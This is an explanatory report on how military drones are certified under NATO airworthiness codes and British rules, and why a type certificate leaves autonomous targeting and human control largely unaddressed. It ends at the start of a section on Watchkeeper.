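# Certification and human control of military drones: why an approved aircraft may still be unsafe when it acts autonomously

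## What is certified, what is autonomous and who is in control

A military drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. The drone, its control station, data link and other supporting equipment together make up an uncrewed aircraft system (UAS). Armed forces use drones for surveillance, supply and attack, and they range from under 250 grams to the size of a crewed jet. Before a drone enters service, several bodies approve different aspects of it. Engineers assess the airframe and software, ordnance specialists assess the weapons, lawyers assess whether those weapons are lawful, and commanders assess the crew.

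Most of these approvals date from a time when every aircraft had a pilot. Software now does part of the pilot's work, and in some weapons it also picks the target. It is an open question how much people can learn about a drone's behaviour from the approval of its design. The answer depends on the meaning of a few terms that engineers, lawyers and officers use differently.

### Airworthiness and the type certificate

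Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness to fly without unacceptable danger to its crew, other aircraft or people below. In the UK, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Master Glossary* (2026), a draft whose consultation closed in July, describes it as "a technical attribute of materiel". The US Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) defines it as the property of a configuration "to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight in accordance with approved usage limits". Both definitions apply to a machine in a particular build, flying within particular limits, so a finding of airworthiness no longer covers an aircraft if its build changes or it flies outside those limits.

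A type certificate is an authority's formal finding that a design meets a stated set of airworthiness requirements. The applicant and the authority agree on these requirements, which are called the certification basis. They come from an airworthiness code, with special conditions added where the code does not fit the design. In the UK, according to the Military Aviation Authority, the default code is the defence standard Def Stan 00-970. The applicant then builds a case that the design complies, supported by argument and evidence. The authority reviews the case and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. The certificate covers the type design, meaning the drawings and specifications that every production aircraft must match.

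The European Defence Agency's *Type Certification Basis Tailoring Guidebook* (2014) includes a check that each requirement is unambiguous, verifiable and realistic. A rule that a wing must bear a stated load passes easily, since engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but a rule that the aircraft must behave sensibly in situations nobody has thought of does not pass, at least not in that form.

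An approved aircraft still carries some risk, and under the US policy the appropriate official must accept that risk before it flies. For drones, the assessment may leave out the risk to aircrew, but it still includes the risk to people on the ground. When there is no time for a proper assessment, the policy still lets commanders fly missions with whatever practical precautions they can take.

Military authorities oversee military aircraft partly for legal reasons. Canada's Aeronautics Act makes the defence minister responsible for them, and the commander of the air force serves as airworthiness authority, according to the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 2015-0, Airworthiness*. The practical reason is that civil certificates are based on civil uses. The US Department of Defense accepts a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, the civil regulator, only as a starting point.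 The military authority must first address any differences in configuration, flight profile, intended use and operating environment.

An air force that approves its own aircraft has a conflict of interest. The US policy tries to address this by requiring the airworthiness organisation to be independent enough of the purchasing programme, and of operational influence, to judge objectively. But the organisation and the programme are still in the same department, so this independence is probably a weaker safeguard than a separate regulator's would be.

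### Automated and autonomous functions

In the doctoral thesis *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, US naval officer Costello (2020) distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by what their designers foresaw. An automated system does the specific things it was built to do, such as holding an altitude or flying a published approach, while an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Navy jets can land themselves on the pitching deck of an aircraft carrier, but this is still automation under Costello's definition, which does not depend on how little the pilot touches the controls.

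British regulators use a different test. In the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1600*, the rule for sorting drones into risk categories, an autonomous operation is one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, not counting emergency procedures. The authority's draft glossary mixes this test with a measure of how independently the system makes decisions. It grades autonomy from level 1, human operated, to level 5, where the system "makes independent decisions within human-defined goals", but defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow the pilot to intervene in the flight. A drone that made all its own decisions would therefore not meet the definition of an autonomous aircraft if a pilot could overrule them.

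For weapons, the most cited definition comes from a US directive, number 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. It asks, in the words that Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quote, whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Here is how the definitions sort the same four functions:

| Function | Costello: copes with the unforeseen | Military Aviation Authority, RA 1600: pilot cannot intervene | US directive: selects and engages targets |
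|---|---|---|---|
| Flying home by a preset route after the data link fails | No | No, as an emergency procedure | No |
| Choosing a landing zone from its own sensors, with a safety pilot aboard | Yes | No | No |
| Picking and attacking targets unless an operator vetoes | Depends on the software | No | Yes |
| Attacking whatever matches a fixed radar signature, with no data link | No | Yes | Yes |

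The radar-hunting drone is hard to classify. It attacks without anyone approving the target, but its matching rule may be decades old and perfectly predictable, so an engineer who follows Costello would not call it autonomous. Hepworth and colleagues note that most writers now treat autonomy as a spectrum, which is realistic but doesn't give an authority a point at which to start asking for more evidence. The best definition for comparing approvals is the widest one, in which an autonomous function is a task that the system carries out without a person starting or directing each action.

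### Flying and using force

Autonomy in flying covers navigation, landing, and returning home after the data connection to the operator fails (a "lost link"). Autonomy in using force covers finding, selecting and engaging a target. A drone may have a lot of one kind of autonomy and none of the other. A surveillance drone can take off, patrol and land by itself but carry no weapon. A pilot may steer a small attack drone by video for almost the whole flight, with software taking over only for the final approach to the target.

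In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) call that final approach last-mile targeting. They distinguish it from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, from swarms, and from decision-support software that only recommends targets to people. They argue that a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another. Similarly, evidence that a drone lands well by itself does not show that it performs other tasks well by itself.

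### One mission, told three ways

Suppose a drone is searching a wooded road near a village for a mobile rocket launcher, and its software matches a parked vehicle to the launcher.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends the image to its operator and fires only if the operator approves. If the link fails before an answer arrives, the drone does not fire on the vehicle.

With a human on the loop, the software announces an attack and proceeds unless the operator cancels it within, say, twenty seconds. The operator's silence counts as consent, whether the cause is agreement, distraction or a jammed radio. Designers therefore have to decide what the drone does when the link fails. If it continues with the attack, jamming removes human control even though no one on the drone's own side chose to give it up.

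With a human out of the loop, the operator sets an area, a time limit and a description of the target before launch. The drone then searches and strikes, and nobody can approve or stop the attack. People make all their decisions before launch and about a type of vehicle, so nobody checks the particular vehicle the drone attacks, even if it is beside a village.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates direct control, in which a person can intervene by hand, from indirect control, which is exercised through design requirements. In the out-of-the-loop version, direct control ends at launch, and everything after that depends on the design and the limits the operator chose. Labels such as "out-of-the-loop" apply to individual functions rather than whole drones, since the drone may be navigating without help in all three versions. There is no agreement on which of these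 arrangements, if any, provides "meaningful human control" over the weapon.

### The chain of approvals

No single body approves everything that happens on that road. The approvals have a natural order, though in practice they overlap:

1. The airworthiness authority approves the aircraft, with a type certificate for the riskier drones and lighter evidence for the rest. Drones in the UK's top category, called Certified, come under nearly the same rules as crewed aircraft, according to the Military Aviation Authority.

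2. Specialists assess the software, looking for evidence that its developers built and checked it with a rigour to match the harm it could do. RA 1600 requires software assurance in every category, down to drones of under 250 grams. In 2020 the main aviation software standards offered relatively little on autonomous operation, as *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) noted. The Military Aviation Authority (2025) has since pointed developers to methods for software that learns from data.

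3. Regulators examine how the drone carries, releases and jettisons its weapons. In the UK, who regulates an armed drone depends on whether it is meant to come back. A reusable one stays with the Military Aviation Authority, while a one-way attack drone goes to a separate regulator for ordnance and explosives. The draft glossary concedes that loitering munitions, which search or wait over an area and destroy themselves by striking a target, can be hard to place.

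4. Lawyers carry out a weapons review, a state's check that international law does not forbid the new weapon in some or all circumstances. A government may add its own policy approval for autonomous weapons.

5. The armed forces qualify the crew. The US Department of Defense requires drone operators to meet standards of training, evaluation and recent practice, and to have a manual that gives the aircraft's limits. For some drones Australia issues two separate certificates, one for the aircraft and one for its operator, under DASA's *DASR UAS*, the rules of its Defence Aviation Safety Authority.

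6. A commander authorises the particular mission, at a particular place and time and under particular rules on the use of force.

When US naval officials clear an aircraft for flight, Costello explains, they certify that a qualified pilot can use it to complete the mission safely. Engineering evidence supports that clearance, but the pilot's qualification ultimately depends on a commanding officer's decision to trust that person's judgement when conditions stop being normal. Without a pilot, the officer has no one to trust in this way, and Costello found that in 2020 the navy had no approved method for certifying software to make the pilot's decisions.

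### The question a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a design met stated requirements under stated conditions, but the drone may still act unsafely when it makes choices itself.

Costello's thesis on helicopter flight tests offers a small piece of evidence. Experimental software assessed landing zones and flew the helicopter to them while a safety pilot stood by. It managed some difficult tasks, including a landing in a full brownout, the blinding dust cloud that rotors raise over desert. On 12 December 2017, during a scripted demonstration, the helicopter came close enough to some trees to worry the safety pilot. The next day, at roughly the same point in the script, it had climbed to a safe height. On 23 January 2018 it would have flown through trees if the safety pilot had not taken control. According to Costello, the system's picture of its surroundings did not match reality.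 Costello concludes that the software could do the task under controlled conditions but not in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement.

This was a prototype on trial, so it doesn't show a certified drone failing. But the fault was in perception, and no requirement about wings or engines would have caught it.

An authority could, however, write requirements for the choices an aircraft makes as well as for its structure. Costello proposes an envelope within which the system may behave in ways its designers cannot predict exactly, and a protocol for keeping it inside. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a related approach of showing that the software replacing a pilot has the competence required of a human pilot. Both approaches depend on someone being able to define competence beforehand, which is much easier for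 landing in a clearing than for telling a rocket launcher from a timber lorry.

"Safely" also has several possible meanings in the question. It can mean that the drone does not crash, or comes down only where it hurts nobody. It can mean that the drone does not strike the wrong people or objects. Or it can mean that the drone remains under command, so that the people with authority over it can set, change and cancel its task.

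Airworthiness is mainly about preventing crashes. The Military Aviation Authority's broader concept of air safety includes human factors and some cyber security, but it excludes survival in a hostile environment, and NATO's airworthiness codes have their own exclusions. The US definition of an air system includes the weapons on board, but airworthiness there still means completing the flight. A drone could therefore meet that standard on a flight in which it destroyed a bus full of civilians, provided it then landed safely.

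Staying under command is separate from hitting the right target. A drone that carries out a mistaken order strikes the wrong people while fully under command, and one that never receives a recall may destroy the right launcher ten minutes after its commander cancelled the attack. Staying under command can also conflict with safety. A drone that loses its link may have orders to fly straight home, but if its engine is failing and home lies across a town, coming down in the nearest empty field is less dangerous to people below. Somebody has to decide before take-off which should take priority.

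## What the NATO airworthiness codes require and leave out

NATO members agree on common airworthiness requirements for drones, but each member's own authority, not NATO, certifies drones against them. Once one authority finds a drone compliant, other members that have ratified the agreement should give it streamlined approval to fly in their airspace. *STANAG 4671*, a NATO standardisation agreement first published in 2009, covers fixed-wing drones of 150 to 20,000 kg that will regularly share airspace with other traffic. A shorter code, AEP-83, covers fixed-wing drones up to 150 kg, and NATO's *Rotary Wing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2016) covers drones with rotors.

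STANAG 4671 is based on CS-23, the European civil code for small aeroplanes. It keeps that code's paragraph numbers, omits what makes no sense without people on board, and adds parts on the data link and the control station. Much of the text concerns fuel tanks, firewalls and propellers, and an applicant can prove compliance by ordinary measurement. If a drone lands by parachute, for instance, the accepted tests include at least 48 drops in which the canopy must open within three seconds, plus 0.022 seconds for every kilogram of take-off weight above 113.4. The canopy of a 500 kg drone therefore has about 11.5 seconds to open.

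The edition now in force dates from April 2019. The agreement has been cut to six pages, and the technical requirements are in a separate volume, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), numbered AEP-4671. The definitions and figures below come from the 2009 edition, but their framework is still in use. DASA's *Certified Category UAS*, the Australian authority's design guidance for its most strictly regulated drones, refers to the same central paragraph, 1309, in Edition 3.

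### From certification basis to certificate

For most of the drone, the certification basis will be the paragraphs of the code that apply. The authority can add special conditions if the design is unusual, if the intended use is unconventional, or if similar drones have turned out to be unsafe in service. The applicant can propose replacing a paragraph that fits badly with one from another recognised code. The authority and the applicant have to define any special conditions at the start, so somebody has to notice by then what is unusual about the design.

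The applicant also files a "design usage spectrum", a description of the sorties the drone will typically fly. The certificate applies only to that spectrum, and adding a mission may mean certifying the drone again. The spectrum describes sorties by height, time, speed, mass and configuration, largely so that engineers can predict fatigue in the structure. These figures would stay the same if an air force changed what the drone attacked but not how it flew.

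Paragraph 1309 contains the safety targets. It requires the applicant to prove "an acceptable inverse relationship" between the likelihood and severity of a failure condition, which is an effect on the drone, people or property that one or more failures cause or contribute to. NATO accepts civil aviation's method for finding these conditions. Engineers list every function of the aircraft, the control station and the link, and work out what happens if each one stops or goes wrong. They grade the results by severity and trace the possible causes of the serious ones, usually in a fault tree, down to parts whose failure rates they can estimate. A separate analysis looks for single causes that could disable several parts together.

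The severity classes in the 2009 edition, with the software level that each one demands when there is no redundancy, are as follows:

| Severity | Worst credible outcome | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone, or any failure that could kill the drone's crew or ground staff | B |
| Hazardous | A controlled end to the flight, or a forced landing, that may destroy the drone but should not kill anyone; or serious injury to crew or ground staff | C |
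| Major | An emergency landing at a predefined site, with no serious injury expected; or injury to crew or ground staff | D |
| Minor | A slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | E |
| No safety effect | None | E |

In a code for crewed aircraft, a crash is catastrophic wherever it happens, because it will probably kill the people on board. The drone code counts only people on the ground, so the same engine failure can be catastrophic or merely hazardous depending on whether the drone can still steer towards an empty field. In the drone code, "uncontrolled" flight also includes flight outside the planned or contingency area, even if the drone is flying smoothly.

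The probability bands run from "frequent", more than once in a thousand flight hours, to "extremely improbable", less than once in a million. Catastrophic conditions belong in the rarest band. A single drone would have to fly nonstop for 114 years to log a million hours, so applicants calculate the rate instead of observing it. A separate rule, which does not depend on calculation, is that no single failure may have a catastrophic effect. The exceptions are cases such as some mechanical failures, where the applicant can reasonably show that the failure is extremely improbable.

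### A failure-rate calculation

Suppose a drone has two flight control computers, either of which can fly it alone. If both fail, the drone falls out of control, which is catastrophic. Each computer fails once in 5,000 hours on average, flights last ten hours, and technicians check both computers before every flight.

The chance that a particular computer fails during a flight is 10 divided by 5,000, or 0.002. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million flights. Dividing by ten hours gives 0.4 failures per million flight hours, which is within the limit of one.

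Suppose that one in every hundred computer failures has a cause that stops both computers at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply. These shared failures alone would occur twice per million hours (1/100 × 1/5,000), so the design would miss its target even though each computer is as reliable as before. Even without the shared fault, the design would lose both computers about four times per million hours if a computer could fail without warning and technicians checked the pair only every 100 hours. This is why paragraph 1309 requires the analysis to cover multiple failures and undetected faults.

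This arithmetic does not work for software. Two computers that run the same program contain the same mistakes, and a mistake produces the wrong output whenever its triggering conditions occur, not at some rate per hour. The airworthiness code therefore sets no failure rate for software and instead uses the levels in the table to specify how rigorously developers must work. The table does not include level A, the most demanding. If two independent and dissimilar portions of the software would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, each can drop to level C, though the system as a whole stays at B.

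The calculation can also depend on the crew, because engineers evaluating a failure condition take account of how the crew would respond. Suppose a fault occurs ten times per million hours. If the crew catches 95 per cent of these faults in time, the drone loses control 0.5 times per million hours and passes. If the crew catches only 80 per cent, the drone loses control twice per million hours and fails. The code requires warnings and controls that a crew of average skill can manage, but it does not cover the crew's training or competence. A drone's certification can therefore depend partly on the performance of people whom the certifying engineers never assessed.

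If current technology does not allow every failure condition to meet its own target, NATO accepts up to ten catastrophic failures per million flight hours from all causes combined, provided the design uses well-proven methods. If a drone cannot meet that limit either, the authority decides case by case, and may restrict where the drone flies or accept a higher failure rate because the drone is light or slow.

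These targets are hard to compare with civil ones because they count different things. The NATO code counts failures that could kill, whereas the *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), from the EU's civil aviation regulator, EASA, sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. A drone at the NATO limit of ten such failures per million flight hours would meet the civil target only if ten uncontrolled crashes killed fewer than one person in total. That seems plausible over farmland, but I would not assume it for a ten-tonne drone over a city.

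### Lighter drones and the 66-joule threshold

Designs for drones under 150 kg vary so much that a detailed code would rule out many reasonable ones. NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014), the first edition of AEP-83, therefore sets out broad essential requirements in one column, detailed arguments for meeting them in a second, and acceptable evidence in a third. The essential requirements are mandatory, but an applicant can often replace a detailed argument with another that shows comparable safety. Evidence may come from analysis, rig tests, flight trials, operating experience, design reviews, records of the development process, or any other argument compelling enough to convince the authority.

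The safety target depends on the drone's weight. Below 15 kg, all catastrophic failures together may occur at most once per 10,000 flight hours. From 15 to 150 kg, the limit per flight hour is 0.0015 divided by the maximum take-off weight in kilograms. This allows one catastrophic failure per 40,000 hours for a 60 kg drone and one per 100,000 hours at 150 kg, the same total that the code for larger drones allows as a fallback. The applicant then divides this total by the number of expected catastrophic conditions, or by ten if that number has not been determined. For the 60 kg drone, dividing by ten allows each condition once per 400,000 hours. A hazardous condition may occur ten times as often as each catastrophic one, a major condition 100 times as often and a minor condition 1,000 times as often.

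AEP-83 applies in full only to drones that could hit someone with more than 66 joules of energy. Applicants must calculate this energy from the worst terminal velocity that a foreseeable failure could produce, not the normal cruising speed. Impact energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 1 kg drone reaches 66 joules at about 11.5 metres per second (41 km/h). Without air resistance, it would reach that speed after falling less than seven metres. A 250-gram drone would reach 66 joules at 23 metres per second.

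NATO took the figure from studies of blunt trauma, which suggested that a weaker blow should not kill an unprotected person, and described it as conservative and due for review. The current edition of NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2023) keeps the threshold. The 2014 guidelines let the authority agree requirements case by case for drones below it, with a target of roughly one uncontrolled flight or crash per thousand hours. The threshold covers only the energy of the collision, which is the same for a small drone carrying explosives as for one carrying a camera of equal weight.

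AEP-83 is broader than the larger code in one respect. It requires the applicant to assess and minimise all potential hazards that the payload poses to third parties. Read literally, this would include a weapon striking the wrong person. But the evidence listed for this requirement concerns the payload's effects on the drone's other subsystems, so an applicant could probably satisfy it without discussing targets.

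### What the larger code excludes

The scope statement of STANAG 4671 lists sixteen areas that the code does not cover. Some, such as noise and supersonic flight, have little to do with who or what controls the drone. Six matter a good deal:

| Excluded area | What the code still covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful interference with the data link | Accidental failures of the link | Jamming and false commands |
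| Sense and avoid | Whether equipment fitted for this purpose meets airworthiness requirements | What the equipment must detect and avoid |
| Crew competence, training and licensing | Controls suited to a crew of average skill | Whether the actual crew has that skill |
| Operation of the payload | Dangers the payload poses to the aircraft | Whether a camera and its software identify things correctly |
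| Carriage and release of weapons | Effects of the weapon system on the drone while inactive | Whether the weapon releases safely and hits the right target |
| Flight that is not predetermined, or actions the crew cannot predict | Pre-programmed responses, such as those to a lost link | How the drone behaves when it works out its own response |

The 2019 edition keeps all sixteen exclusions, with only small changes of wording. It also excludes cyber security from its scope, but advises authorities to consider it.

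Because the codes exclude wilful interference, the failure-rate calculations do not include failures that an enemy causes deliberately. An applicant might fit two radio links and calculate that both will rarely fail on the same flight. But an enemy with a powerful enough jammer can block both for as long as the drone is in range, and the reliability of the radios does not affect how often that happens.

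NATO excludes "non-deterministic flight", meaning flight whose profile is not predetermined or in which the crew cannot predict what the drone will do. This exclusion is wider than the term suggests in computer science, where a program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Much learned software is deterministic in that sense. But a drone that plans its own route around a storm would fall outside the code even if its software always chose the same route in the same weather.

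The code uses "autonomous" for predefined processes that run without the crew starting them or stepping in, which Costello would call automation. It excludes nearly everything that is autonomous in Costello's sense.

One-way attack drones, or loitering munitions, are outside the code because the glossary defines an uncrewed aerial vehicle as reusable and not a guided weapon or similar one-shot device. This definition rules them out regardless of the separate list of exclusions.

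### Special military modes

Despite these exclusions, an armed drone can get a type certificate under STANAG 4671. The code provides for "special military modes", such as arming and releasing weapons. The authority can certify a drone even if using such a mode would reduce safety below the level that paragraph 1309 requires, provided that the mode, when switched off, is robustly segregated from the basic system.

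To show this, the applicant has to consider failures in both the weapon system and the flight systems. For example, a short circuit in the dormant weapon wiring must not upset the flight controls, and a fault in the flight computer must not arm a missile. This protects people who live near an airbase, since a drone in transit with its weapons off should be no more dangerous to them than an unarmed drone of the same design.

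The proof no longer applies once the crew switches the mode on. NATO expects national authorities to write special military airworthiness requirements for such uses and to deal with any loss of safety through operating restrictions, such as keeping the drone away from towns. If restrictions are not enough, the type certificate must state that the system is operating below the code's level of safety, and the nation assesses and accepts the risk under its own procedures. The certificate is therefore much more informative about the flight to and from the target area than about the attack.

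### A compliant drone that attacks the wrong vehicle

Suppose the drone searching the wooded road for a rocket launcher weighs 1,500 kg and meets every applicable requirement of STANAG 4671. Its structure is sound, its software has the required assurance levels, and its catastrophic failure rates are within limits. It flies out along a planned route with its weapon mode off.

When the drone is over the road, the crew switches on the weapon mode. The camera films a timber lorry under a tarpaulin, and the recognition software labels it a rocket launcher. The code treats this software as part of the payload's operation, so the applicant had to show only that it would not endanger the aircraft. Its assurance level depends on how its errors could affect the safety of the system. The software picks the target, but a wrong label does not disturb the flight, so the software could be assigned level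 E, the least demanding level.

The operator is on the loop and has twenty seconds to cancel. The code requires that the crew can intervene at any time to keep the flight under safe control, except in cases such as total loss of the link and the last moments of landing. The drone meets this requirement because the crew could turn it or bring it home. The code has no equivalent requirement for stopping an attack. The operator trusts the label and does not cancel. The missile leaves its rail cleanly and kills the lorry's driver, and the drone returns to base with no fault in its log.

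None of the code's severity classes fits this event. Under the code, a death is catastrophic if it results from uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash, or if the victim belongs to the drone's crew or ground staff. The drone was under control throughout and the driver was a bystander, so this death meets neither condition.

Paragraph 1309 opens with a more general duty to reduce the risk to people, including third parties, to a level the authority accepts. An authority could argue that this duty protects the lorry driver, but the scope statement excludes both payload operation and weapon release, and the authority would have no severity class or probability target for judging the software.

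A fighter's type certificate does not cover the pilot's choice of target either, because the air force qualifies the pilot separately. The drone's recognition software goes through no such qualification. The engineers who certify the aircraft and the instructors who qualify the operator can each treat target recognition as someone else's responsibility.

### Which other approvals fill the gaps

NATO anticipates this objection in the scope statement, where it says it expects certifying authorities to approve the excluded areas in other ways, so that together the approvals form a "total aviation safety approach". Where an excluded area needs technical assessment, the authority can add its own conditions to the code. NATO also warns in the introduction that the requirements may not be sufficient for drones with novel or extremely complex features. On this view, an authority that took compliance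 with STANAG 4671 as proof that a drone was safe in every respect would be misusing the code.

This division of labour is reasonable if the other approvals exist, and some do. NATO's *Minimum Training Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators and Pilots* (2019) covers crew training. AEP-107 now covers sense and avoid and, according to UAS Vision's *NATO Publishes New Sense-and-Avoid Standard for UAS in Unsegregated Airspace*, has moved from recommended practice to an implemented standard. NATO is still developing common ways to demonstrate compliance with it, using Britain's Protector drone as a test case. Separate standards suit both subjects because examiners can test a pilot and engineers can measure the distance at which a sensor detects another aircraft.

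Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) fills more of the gaps by accepting Edition 3 of STANAG 4671 only with additions. In about 2021, it noted that the code lacked a proven safety record because designers and authorities had not yet used it much, and it told defence organisations to watch for deficiencies. The additions include requirements for cyber security, navigation, engines and propellers. They also require the applicant to propose design requirements for a detect-and-avoid system if the drone needs one to enter the airspace, because DASA had not written any.

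The additions on weapons are more detailed. The safety case for a crewed aircraft may implicitly rely on the pilot to see that a bomb has failed to separate or feel an unexpected release. DASA does not let drone designers rely on anything an on-board pilot would normally notice or do. Designers should consider extra interlocks in case the link delays or corrupts a command, ways to stop corrupted data from arming a weapon, and a predetermined safe state for weapons when the link is lost.

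DASA also treats poor targeting as a danger to the public, which the NATO code does not. It aims for drones to target weapons as effectively as crewed aircraft do, and requires designs to account for hazards to "timely and accurate" targeting. This is good evidence that an airworthiness authority can address where a weapon lands. However, the hazards it names are the missing pilot, low-integrity satellite navigation, and a slow, broken or corrupted data link. These could send a weapon to the wrong place after someone has chosen the right target. The guidance does not mention the separate problem of software that mistakes a timber lorry for a rocket launcher.

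Australia has a rule for flight that the crew cannot predict, but no technical standard. The applicant must propose suitable design requirements for approval, and these need to cover only behaviour that could directly harm airworthiness. For a drone that chooses its own search pattern, the applicant would have to show that it stays clear of other aircraft and does not crash. The applicant would not have to show that the drone searches the right road or recognises what it finds there, unless this affected the safety of the flight.

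## Which drones are certified, and how approved drones have fared

The NATO codes apply when an authority decides that a drone needs a type certificate, which is very rare in Britain. Commodore Neil Mathieson, the Military Aviation Authority's head of regulation and certification, told a London conference in October 2026 that "of 180 odd uncrewed systems in the UK inventory, only one is certified" (Allison, 2026, *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator*). He was presumably counting types of drone, not individual aircraft. The certified one is Protector, the Royal Air Force's version of the MQ-9B, made by the American company General Atomics.

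The other types still need permission to fly. How much evidence each one needs depends on its category under RA 1600, which the authority substantially rewrote in November 2025 (Issue 10).

### How Britain sorts its drones

RA 1600 has three main categories, Open, Specific and Certified, with names taken from civil drone rules. It requires more evidence for drones that pose more danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. According to the Military Aviation Authority, that danger depends on the drone's mass, size, speed, energy and range, the strength of its data link, the airspace, how many people are exposed and for how long, and how well the crew is trained.

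| Category | Weight | Where it may fly | Who answers for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A1 | Under 250 g | Within the pilot's sight, up to 120 m high | An officer of at least army captain's rank |
| Open A2 | Under 4 kg | As A1, and normally at least 30 m from uninvolved people | An officer of at least lieutenant colonel's rank |
| Open A3 | Under 25 kg | As A1, and at least 50 m from uninvolved people | As A2 |
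| Specific S1 | Under 25 kg | Up to 2 km from the pilot, in airspace set apart from other traffic | As A2 |
| Specific S2 | Any | Any distance or height, including over crowded areas, but in separate airspace when out of sight over Britain | A senior "duty holder", with an engineer responsible for the design |
| Certified | Any | As S2, and among other traffic if it can avoid aircraft even after losing its link | As S2 |

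For an Open or S1 drone, the unit that wants to fly it fills in a safety checklist covering the drone's known failure modes, its response to a lost link, and the work done to assure its software. A panel reviews the answers, normally within 60 working days, and issues a letter that is valid for up to two years. Units must justify any speed above 19 metres per second. At that speed, a 250-gram drone carries about 45 joules of kinetic energy, which is below NATO's 66-joule threshold, but a 4 kg drone carries about 720 joules and a 25 kg drone about 4,500.

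S2 is much more demanding. The applicant normally needs a safety case, agreed safety targets, approved design and maintenance organisations, and a formal release to service or permit to fly, but does not need a type certificate.

A drone belongs in Certified, the top category, rather than S2 when the authority judges that the remaining risk to life is too great without certification. No weight or speed threshold separates the two categories. The authority can also approve a drone with the characteristics of a Certified one in a lower category if the overall safety argument is good enough. In principle, a large drone that stays in separate airspace could therefore avoid certification.

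### Weapons and autonomy in each category

Arming an Open or Specific drone requires a Special Purpose Clearance from the authority. A Certified drone does not need one, because the full set of military aviation rules already applies to it.

The checklist for these clearances covers where the drone will fly, how the unit will keep other aircraft away, which populated areas are nearby, what extra training the crew will have and how long the clearance should last. Applicants in S2 and Certified must also describe the munition and how the drone will deliver it, plan for the separate approval of the ordnance, and say where the drone will fly armed and unarmed. This information is useful for judging the risk that a bomb will fall off over a village next to the range, but it does not cover how the crew or the software will recognise a target.

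Small drones that a pilot steers through video goggles have proved effective in war, often by flying into their targets. The authority's clearance may therefore also let units practise deliberately flying them into the ground, which would otherwise count as an accident.

Autonomous operations need no special clearance. In every category, including the one for drones under 250 grams, a unit may fly drones even if the remote pilot cannot intervene, provided it has procedures for whatever the pilot is not directly controlling, including emergencies such as a lost link. The requirement is worded the same way for a toy-sized quadcopter and a drone of several tonnes. Drones in the Open category must stay within the pilot's sight, but the pilot may still be unable to stop them.

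So an armed S1 drone that attacks without a link would need a clearance for its weapon, but only procedures for its autonomy. The panel could require more, since it can reject an application or move a drone to a higher category, and Mathieson named complexity as one possible trigger for certification. The authority has also issued a notice on AI. But RA 1600 does not set a level of autonomy at which the panel must require more than procedures.

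### Why only one type is certified

Mathieson says that whether a drone needs certification depends on a combination of its size, speed, complexity and job. Any drone that carries people, including casualties being evacuated, clearly needs it. Most of the drones Britain flies are smaller and simpler than those.

The other reason is a lack of demand. Someone from a drone company asked how anyone could guarantee the behaviour of the latches on an autonomous aircraft carrying 400 kg unless its developers had built the software to a standard such as DO-178C, the civil benchmark. Mathieson agreed that large drones sharing airspace with airliners might need certification to the same level as crewed aircraft, but said the armed forces were not asking for such drones yet. Another panellist expected that to change at the start of 2027 and pointed out that the uncrewed jets meant to accompany fighters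 now weigh eight or nine tonnes.

Mathieson gave the example of an airliner from Heathrow hitting a badly certified drone. That danger does not depend on what the drone is for, so an unarmed eight-tonne tanker would raise the same concern as an eight-tonne bomber.

Mathieson also told companies that the authority had so far found "a route to yes" in every case. This could mean that the authority is good at working out what evidence an unusual design needs, or that it finds it hard to refuse. Mathieson did not say how many applicants redesigned their drones, accepted tight restrictions or gave up, which would help to show which explanation is right.

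### Protector: eleven years and a separate weapons test

General Atomics spent 11 years and $500 million on the effort that led to British certification of its MQ-9B drone, according to *General Atomics touts UK breakthrough in drone airspace integration* (Sprenger, 2025). The company designed the aircraft from the start to fly among other traffic, and worked for years with military and civil regulators. Some of the money probably paid for engineering the drone would have needed anyway, so the certificate itself probably cost less than $500 million.

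Certification mainly gave the RAF access to airspace. Protector can fly alongside crewed aircraft and operates directly from RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire. Its predecessor, the armed MQ-9A Reaper, could not do so from Britain. Reaper had no type certificate when the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety regulator and accident investigator, reviewed the subject in 2018. It flew under restrictions, with a senior officer managing the risks and the defence secretary informed of them. Britain therefore spent years dropping bombs abroad from an uncertified drone, but needed certification to fly a similar one over Lincolnshire. This is consistent if a certificate is meant to protect people under the flight path and in other aircraft.

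Protector still needed weapons approval after its type certificate, which had been announced by May 2025. Greet (2026) reported in *Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing* that General Atomics finished qualification testing with the Paveway IV guided bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile on 18 June 2026. The company ran the tests in southern California, the first time it had led this work for a customer.

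The certificate for the basic aircraft cannot show that it can carry and launch two particular weapons, so this kind of qualification adds that evidence. It matters for the safety of the ground crew who load the bomb and of anyone underneath if the bomb fails to release from its rack. The air force relies on Protector's trained remote crew to choose the right target.

Protector may also have carried a live weapon before its qualification was complete. Official photographs from the RAF's base in Cyprus show one on operations with a Paveway IV bomb, and Greet suggests the ministry may have cleared the bomb early as an urgent requirement. The evidence is thin, because the photographs came to notice on 23 June, five days after the tests ended. Early clearance would be lawful, but it would mean the RAF used the drone armed before engineers had finished its weapons tests.

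### What the authorities had approved for Watchkeeper

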